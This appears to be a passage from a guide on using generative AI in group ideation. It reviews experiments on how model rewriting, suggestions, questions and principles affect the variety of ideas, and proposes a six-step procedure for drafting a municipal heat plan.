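What happens after someone writes down an idea also matters. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses of car parts such as cameras and sensors. In three of the five groups, participants wrote an idea alone and then worked on it with GPT-4.1 in one of these ways:

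- The model rewrote the idea, and the participant could edit the result.
- The model suggested alternatives and improvements, and the participant did the rewriting.
- The model offered facts and analogies to help the participant find alternatives, then asked questions about the one they chose.

Ideas moved 0.09 closer to the group's typical first idea, in embedding distance, after the model rewrote them. They moved 0.03 closer with suggestions and 0.07 further away with questions. Final ideas were much more varied in the question group than in the rewriting group (a difference of 0.76 standard deviations). Four raters from a carmaker's innovation department judged both groups' ideas better than those of people without a model, though the gain was larger with rewriting. A second experiment with 640 people, on products for students, supported the main conclusions.

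So writing first doesn't protect an unusual idea if a model then rewrites it. In a sample of 20 conversations from the rewriting group, 18 participants simply accepted the new version. Questions take more effort, but they leave the participant to develop the idea. One participant proposed using car cameras for video calls, learned that they also work in the dark, and turned the idea into a security system.

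A fourth group could chat with GPT-4.1 however they liked. Their ideas were as varied as the question group's, but no better than those of people without a model. So the official doesn't need special software to keep ideas varied, though guided questions may help improve them.

### Principles and analogies instead of finished options

A finished option such as "open a cooling centre in the library" is easy to copy because it can go straight into a plan. A principle such as "bring the cool air to the person" could lead one reader to lend out fans and another to set up a mobile cool room. Anderson's team believes the cryptic cards kept people's ideas more varied for this reason, and proposes that models could give similarly incomplete replies. None of the 61 studies in *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) tested a way to adjust the balance between usable ideas and prompts for human thinking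 in a model's replies.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different way to reduce design fixation. A model could show designers variants of a successful example that look different but keep what makes it work, instead of showing the example itself. The paper offers a framework for product development and doesn't test this advice.

That advice suits a logo or a chair better than a list of policies. The heat plan needs options with different central ideas. Variants of a neighbouring city's cooling centre might use a church, a cinema or a bus, but all of them would still require people to leave home.

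*BIOSPARK* (Kang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that offers analogies from nature. In a study with twelve users, it led to more ideas, higher creativity ratings and a wider range of animals and plants as inspiration than a comparison tool did. More varied inspiration doesn't guarantee more varied solutions, because a gecko and an octopus could both suggest a better grip.

The tool also did much of the work of turning analogies into designs. For instance, it could propose a bike mount with a slippery coating, based on a snail's slime. We therefore can't tell from the study whether people benefited from the principles or from the finished ideas. An earlier version left more of this work to designers, but its analogies could be too incomplete to help. Designers struggled to see what "bugs, birds, and dolphins" had to do with reducing turbulence.

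People can also copy a principle. Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026) recommends asking a model how to approach a problem instead of asking for answers. But in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, this kind of help had a lasting negative effect. One group saw ideas, and another saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, the checklist of changes. After three rounds, everyone played a computer game for a minute, then found uses for a new object without help.

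In that last round, people who had seen strategies were less original than people who had never had help, and their ideas were more alike, probably because applying the same few strategies to every object leads to similar results. People who had seen finished ideas showed no clear loss. The test came only minutes later, so it doesn't show a permanent effect.

If the official wants to use principles, it makes sense to give each colleague a different one, but only after they have written their own lists. One might get "cool the person, not the building" and another "remove the reason people stay in a hot room". No experiment here tested dividing up principles this way.

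### An order of work for the heat plan

The following procedure assumes about six contributors, such as a home-care nurse, a housing officer, an engineer, an employer, a landlord and a top-floor tenant. The words in brackets give the basis for each step.

1. **Everyone writes a private list (experiments).** Contributors work without a model for fifteen minutes, then try again after a warning that most people miss about half of what matters to them. Deng and colleagues found that different people's first ideas vary more than those from separate sessions of a model. Terwiesch and colleagues found that even with 1,000 ideas from a model, some kinds of human product idea remained harder to reach.

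2. **The official collects the model's lists separately (one small experiment and reasoning).** The timing experiment supports keeping these lists from contributors until they have handed in their own. The official also keeps the contributors' ideas out of the prompts, because any example could steer the model.

3. **Contributors develop their own ideas with questions (experiments).** The nurse might ask the model for three questions about evening phone calls, with an instruction not to rewrite the proposal. A question about people who can't hear the phone could lead to visits or a light signal. Contributors can then read the model's lists and add anything new, marking it as a later addition.

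4. **Someone merges the lists without names (older experiments and reasoning).** De Freitas and colleagues suggest an anonymous pool in a common format, so that rank and polished writing have less influence. They cite older evidence that groups can do better when members work alone before meeting. In their version, people use a model from the start. A model can help group near-duplicates, but a person should check that it hasn't merged two measures that reach different people.

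5. **A named person adds what is absent (reasoning).** This person compares the pool with the objectives and the morphological box, then adds an option for each important gap or records why none is possible. They can't delete anything. They should also talk to people who already cope with the problem, such as tenants who sleep in a stairwell on hot nights, since their solutions may never have appeared in writing.

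6. **The group discusses the full pool (older experiments and reasoning).** Junior members speak first, and contributors learn who proposed what only after the group has made a shortlist. De Freitas's team cites a study in which judging feasibility before novelty led to better selections on average, while the opposite order led to more variable ones. The official could use the first order for most of the plan and the second for a small trial.

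The fifth step has the least evidence behind it, but it addresses a problem the others don't. Six people and a model can all overlook the same option, and people discussing the pool will mostly talk about what is already in it. In the campus parking experiment, students greatly underestimated how many good options they had missed. If everyone shares the job of finding gaps, each person can assume somebody else has done it.

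The city could test the procedure by keeping a hidden record of where each option came from. If, over several plans, the private lists add no workable options that the model missed, contributors can stop writing them. An official working alone can shorten the procedure by writing a list, reading the model's, and then asking one person from outside the office what both lists left out.
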